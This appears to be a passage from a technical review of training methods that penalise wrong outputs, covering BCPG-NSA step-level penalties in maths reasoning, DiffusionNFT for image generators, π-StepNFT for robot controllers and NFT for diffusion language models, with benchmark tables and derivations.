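A model that reasons at length may find the right answer and then abandon it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model had to add the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly found 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but calculated 105 + 196 as 299 instead of 301 and got a sum of 2,093. It then added the terms one by one and got the correct sum, 2,107. After noting the conflict, it repeated its earlier mistake and gave 2,093 as its final answer. An ordinary penalty on this answer also makes the correct addition less likely.

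Their method, BCPG-NSA, reduces the penalty on such steps. It works on a fixed set of answers that the model generated before training:

1. A checker marks each final result, and a text-segmentation model divides the wrong answers into steps.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, judges each step with the reference answer in view. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong. A step that corrects the error or starts a valid new approach counts as right.
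3. Qwen-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to score individual steps, judges them too. A step counts as sound only if both judges accept it.
4. The model trains on all the answers, with half the usual penalty on sound steps in wrong ones.

For one answer with verdict $r$, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\left[\sum_t \beta_t\,(r - \hat r_q) \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \frac{\tau}{2}\left(\log R\right)^2\right]$$

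where $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for tokens in the sound steps of a wrong answer and 1 for all others. If 24 of 32 answers are right, a token in a faulty step has a weight of −0.75 and one in a sound step −0.375. A $\beta_t$ of zero would remove the penalty on sound steps, and a negative value would reward them.

The squared term limits how far the probability of a wrong answer can fall. With $\tau = 0.001$ and a weight of −0.75 on every token, the penalty and the squared term balance when $\log R = -750$. The wrong answers averaged about 7,900 tokens, so each token's probability drops by only about 9% on average.

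| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6 | 49.6 | 66.1 |
| RFT | 62.9 | 50.8 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| GRPO on the fixed answers | 70.5 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| Same method, equal penalty on all steps | 70.5 | 52.0 | 67.4 |
| BCPG-NSA | 72.2 | 54.4 | 68.4 |

BCPG-NSA beat RFT by 3.8 points and DPO by 2.6 on an average of tests that include MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Only about one point came from treating the sound steps in wrong answers differently.

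The choice of judge made little difference. Averaged over the two AIME tests, the method scored 62.8 with Claude alone, 63.1 with the reward model alone and 63.3 with both, compared with 61.3 with equal penalties. Yet the judges often disagreed. Of the 118 million tokens in wrong answers, 65 million were in steps that Claude accepted, 38 million were in steps that the reward model accepted, and only 26 million were in steps that both accepted. Including the tokens that both rejected, the judges agreed on 57% of tokens, whereas independent judgements with the same acceptance rates would agree on 48%.

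The method therefore improved accuracy even though its labels were rather unreliable. Some of the gain might come from penalising wrong answers less overall, regardless of which steps get the lighter penalty. Applying the lighter penalty to the same number of randomly chosen steps would test this.

### Choosing among wrong answers

Near misses are promising training examples when a checker can confirm they are wrong. Obvious errors are of limited use in DPO because its updates shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out. NFT gives more weight to errors on questions the model usually gets right, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense on the same question.

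In open-ended conversation, a rejected answer that is too close in quality to the preferred one can be a poor choice because it may still be good, whereas a nearly correct sum is still wrong. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt and ranked them with a reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they chose preferred answers that scored two standard deviations above the mean. The trained model's win rate was 48.2% when rejected answers were two standard deviations below the mean, but only 34.6% when they were one standard deviation above it. The most effective rejected answers were thus clearly bad, though not the very worst.

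Near misses in mathematics also increase the risk of likelihood displacement, as *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* proves for GRPO. Likra avoids the problem by training separate copies of the model on right and wrong answers. A method that trains one model on both probably needs some way to protect the steps that right and wrong answers share.

The quality of the preferred answers may matter more than the choice of wrong ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately. On UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score ranged from 33.6 to 36.5 when the rejected answers were changed, and from 25.8 to 36.5 when the preferred ones were. The paper also shows that if the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones are unfiltered samples from the current model, DPO is close to plain imitation, because penalising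 all of a model's own fresh answers equally has no effect on average. Using a checker to select only the wrong answers prevents this. The experiments used general preference data, so the choice of wrong answers could matter more in mathematics.

Penalising whole answers makes more sense when a model rarely recovers from a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a model with little prior training in reasoning, early errors usually carried through to the end. Treating steps separately is more useful when a model corrects itself and then goes wrong again, as in the sum of multiples of 7.

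Some methods work without outside judges. *TTPO* (2026) penalises only half the tokens in a wrong answer, mainly those the model itself found unlikely, and Negative Self-Distillation uses its token gate. TTPO's rule protects routine correct steps, but it can also leave confident mistakes unpenalised.

When training penalizes wrong answers, the model's own errors are the natural choice, because a mistake it would never make leaves little to correct. Another model's errors also call for caution because very improbable wrong answers can dominate GRPO's updates, as they did in agent search. Another model's errors can still help in DPO, where mistakes from Di and colleagues' Qwen generator slightly improved Llama. When training imitates wrong answers, another model's are preferable because they may contain methods the student hasn't learned, while imitating its own mainly reinforces its mistakes.

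## The same idea in image generators and robot controllers

Image generators and many robot controllers produce their outputs by gradually removing noise, so calculating the probability of a finished output takes a lot of compute. GRPO requires that probability, but NFT's split into a positive and a negative part can be trained without it, using an ordinary supervised loss. DiffusionNFT applies the split to images, and the developers of several 2026 image models have adopted it. π-StepNFT adapts it to robots. Most of the image work gets its rewards from reward models, so it tests NFT's loss but not whether a model can learn without outside feedback.

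### Models without a cheap likelihood

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an image over many small steps. The probability of a particular image is harder to compute than that of a language model's answer, and requires either a compute-heavy numerical calculation or an approximation. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 adaptation of GRPO, adds fresh noise at every step, which makes each step's probability easy to compute. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, object that this ties training to one kind of sampler and requires storing every intermediate step.

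Their method goes back to the way developers pretrain these models. A flow model learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which the pixels should change for every noisy image and noise level. The model makes an image by starting from pure noise and following this field.

To train it, a program mixes an image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ and asks the model for the velocity that leads from one to the other:

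$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x, \qquad v = x - \epsilon$$

Many images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their velocities. No probability appears in this loss. (Zheng and colleagues run time from image to noise, which only flips the signs.)

### Mirrored velocities

As in NFT with graded rewards, the reward $r$ is the probability that an image counts as good. The old policy again splits into a positive and a negative part, and so does its velocity field:

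$$v_{\text{old}} = \alpha\, v^+ + (1-\alpha)\, v^-$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average reward of the images that could lie behind $x_t$. It plays the role that $V_t$, the chance of success from a partial answer, plays in text. The direction of improvement runs from the negative field through the old one to the positive one:

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(v^+ - v_{\text{old}}) = (1-\alpha)\,(v_{\text{old}} - v^-)$$

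DiffusionNFT trains one network, $v_\theta$, and derives two velocities from it, placed symmetrically around the old one:

$$v_\theta^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_\theta^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

The loss fits the first to good images and the second to bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\|v_\theta^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^- - v\|^2 \,\right]$$

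With unlimited data and model capacity, the loss is lowest at $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\beta}\Delta$. The loss can't fall below zero, so a bad image can't push the model away without limit. With $\beta = 1$, training pulls the model towards the reflection of the bad image's velocity through the old prediction.

The formula also contains no success rate. In text, NFT applies one estimated rate to every token, but here the averaging supplies the correct $\alpha$ for each noisy image. The drawback is that the minimum equals the positive part only where $\alpha = \beta/2$.

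### An image with one pixel

Suppose an image is a single pixel, either bright (1) or dark (0), and only bright pixels are rewarded. The old model produces bright pixels 30% of the time. Starting from a noise value of 0, the velocity is 1 for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one, so the old model predicts a velocity of 0.3, and $\Delta$ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

With $\beta = 1$, bright samples pull the prediction towards 1 and dark samples pull it towards 0.6, the reflection of 0 about 0.3. The best fit is the weighted average, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which equals 0.3 + 2 × 0.21. The dark samples therefore help move the prediction towards bright pixels.

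If the old model produced bright pixels 80% of the time, the same calculation would give 1.12, which overshoots the bright pixel. A smaller $\beta$ makes the overshoot larger. Zheng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in their largest run because it raises rewards faster. At that setting, training to the exact minimum would move the prediction from 0.3 to 4.5. Their training presumably stops far short of the minimum in each round.

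Two other choices keep the steps moderate. The program rescales the rewards for each prompt so that an average image gets 0.5, the value of $\alpha$ at which $\beta = 1$ gives exactly the positive part. It also moves the old policy gradually toward the trained one. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the old policy completely after every round, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

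### What "25 times" measures

Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters. Each run in the table trained on a single reward. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The text reward measures whether a program can read the requested words in the image. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's preferences.

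| Reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.97 after 4,000 rounds | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text | 0.12 | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

The final scores are close, so the advantage is mainly training speed. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient in wall-clock training time across four tasks. These ratios don't measure how fast the finished model makes images. The numbers of rounds in the table differ by factors of only 2 to 7, so the largest ratios presumably also depend on shorter rounds or on the score chosen as the endpoint for timing.

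The rise on GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 also overstates what the model learned. Users normally run such a model with classifier-free guidance, which computes each prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance alone brings the untrained model to 0.63, about half of that rise. DiffusionNFT works without guidance, so part of its gain replaces the improvement that guidance already provided.

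In the ablation on negative samples, rewards collapsed almost at once without the loss on bad images. In the NFT experiments on text, by contrast, RFT produced about 80% of the gain. Zheng and colleagues note the difference but don't explain it, so it's unclear whether bad images carry more information than wrong answers or merely keep this kind of training stable.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

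Even the GenEval and text rewards use trained networks to recognise objects and letters. The largest DiffusionNFT run combined these rewards with three scores from reward models. A high score on such rewards guarantees much less than matching the stored answer to a maths problem, because an image can score well and still be poor in ways the rewards don't measure.

In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained with DiffusionNFT on the text reward scored 0.971 on that reward but only 0.035 on GenEval. It could write the requested words while leaving out the scene around them. Turning on guidance after training raised the GenEval score to 0.265 but cut the text score to 0.192.

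Training directly on guided images made the model collapse. The reflection is correct only if the old prediction equals the true average velocity of the images the model produces, and guidance makes the two differ. If guidance raised the old prediction for the pixel to 0.4 while 30% of pixels still came out bright, the reflection of a dark pixel would move from 0.6 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues train an auxiliary network to estimate the true average and reflect around that instead. Their model scored 0.975 on text and 0.488 on GenEval, still below the 0.636 of the untrained model with guidance.

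DiffusionNFT can also make a model's images less varied. In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that after training, different starting noise led to similar images for the same prompt. Their repair method raised a measure of diversity by 58.8% on a model trained with PickScore and by 55.0% on one trained with GenEval, while keeping about 99% of the reward.

Chen and colleagues saw the opposite in text, where entropy rose under NFT. The reward may be part of the reason. A checker scores all right answers the same, and NFT's target keeps them in their old proportions. With a graded score, some images are always above average, so each round shifts more probability to the highest scorers. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a penalty for drifting from the original model helps limit exploitation of the reward, with fewer images that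 have blank white backgrounds.

### Following each step of a robot's movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Many recent ones generate each movement with a velocity field. *π-StepNFT* keeps DiffusionNFT's mirrored velocities but trains on the steps the sampler took, rather than on noisy states rebuilt from the finished output.

The denoising path matters more for a robot than for an image, because a small change along it alters the movement, which changes what the robot sees and does next. Adding noise at each step lets the robot try more variations, but a loss based only on the finished movement doesn't use the steps that led to it. With the original DiffusionNFT, success on a set of simulated tasks stayed below 70%.

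At one randomly chosen step, π-StepNFT predicts the next state twice, once with each mirrored velocity. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the squared distances from these predictions to the state the sampler reached, divided by the variance of the noise. The loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,y\,(E^+ - E^-)/2}\right), \qquad y = 2r - 1$$

so $y$ is +1 if the robot succeeded and −1 if it failed. Suppose the old policy would on average have moved one coordinate to 0.50, and noise took it to 0.53. After a success, training shifts the average upwards. After a failure, it shifts it downwards.

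Unlike DiffusionNFT's squared error, this loss has no built-in penalty for moving far from the old policy. The researchers added a small penalty, and performance dropped when they removed it.

The table gives two robot models' success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Every reinforcement learning method started from the same model, which was trained to imitate a small number of demonstrations.

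| Training | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating few demonstrations | 57.6 | 77.1 |
| then GRPO | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| then π-StepNFT | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| then π-StepNFT with a value network | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| then PPO | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| Imitating the full set of demonstrations | 94.2 | 96.9 |

π-StepNFT made up most of the gap left by the missing demonstrations and slightly outscored GRPO, but PPO did best. The simulator reports only success or failure, so this setting is closer to mathematics with an answer checker than the image experiments are.

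The value network, of the kind PPO uses, helped most on the longest tasks, where it raised π0.5 from 79.8% to 88.4%. Without it, every movement in a failed attempt counts as equally bad.

On ManiSkill, another simulator, π-StepNFT coped better than two versions of PPO with changes in appearance that the robot had not trained on. It averaged 75.3% over five such changes, against 66.2% and 69.8% for the PPO versions. Both PPO versions were 5 to 7 points ahead under the original conditions.

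### Adoption, and the way back to text

DiffusionNFT has become a common last stage in training image models. *SeFi-Image* (2026) and *Mage-Flow* (2026) use it to train image generators, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) and *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) use it to train editing systems.

*Lens* (2026) describes a DiffusionNFT training stage for Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter image generator. At each step, the model made 24 images for each of 48 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini graded every image against about ten criteria written for its prompt, plus a general one about physical plausibility. The stage took 180 steps on 64 GPUs. Training on all 8,406 prompts gave a GenEval score of 0.930, compared with 0.916 for a quarter of them. The ablations varied the prompts but not the algorithm, so they don't show whether DiffusionNFT beats the alternatives.

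This adoption is good evidence that the implicit negative policy is practical and works with many kinds of reward, but weak evidence that NFT should replace GRPO in ordinary language models. Those models provide exact probabilities with almost no extra computation, so the main reason for preferring NFT in image generation doesn't apply, and on text NFT only matched DAPO.

Diffusion language models are a partial exception. They write by refining many positions at once, so the probability of a whole answer is again hard to compute. In *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment*, Kang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the mirrored policies to these models, using rewards from an answer checker. They report that this performed as well as or better than methods that approximate the probability. However, their loss compares the trained model with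 a reference copy and provides no gradient while the two are identical.

Results on GSM8K are more modest than those for images. With one diffusion language model, Liu and colleagues found that standard NFT raised pass@1 from 39.2% to 41.7% before training collapsed, and left pass@8 at about 67%. Their corrected version reached 43.0% pass@1 and 68.6% pass@8. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports that an NFT stage raised pass@1 from 41.1% to 43.1% but lowered pass@8 from 64.5% to 62.4%. Training on negative samples therefore doesn't always preserve the variety of a model's answers, although it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with ordinary language models.
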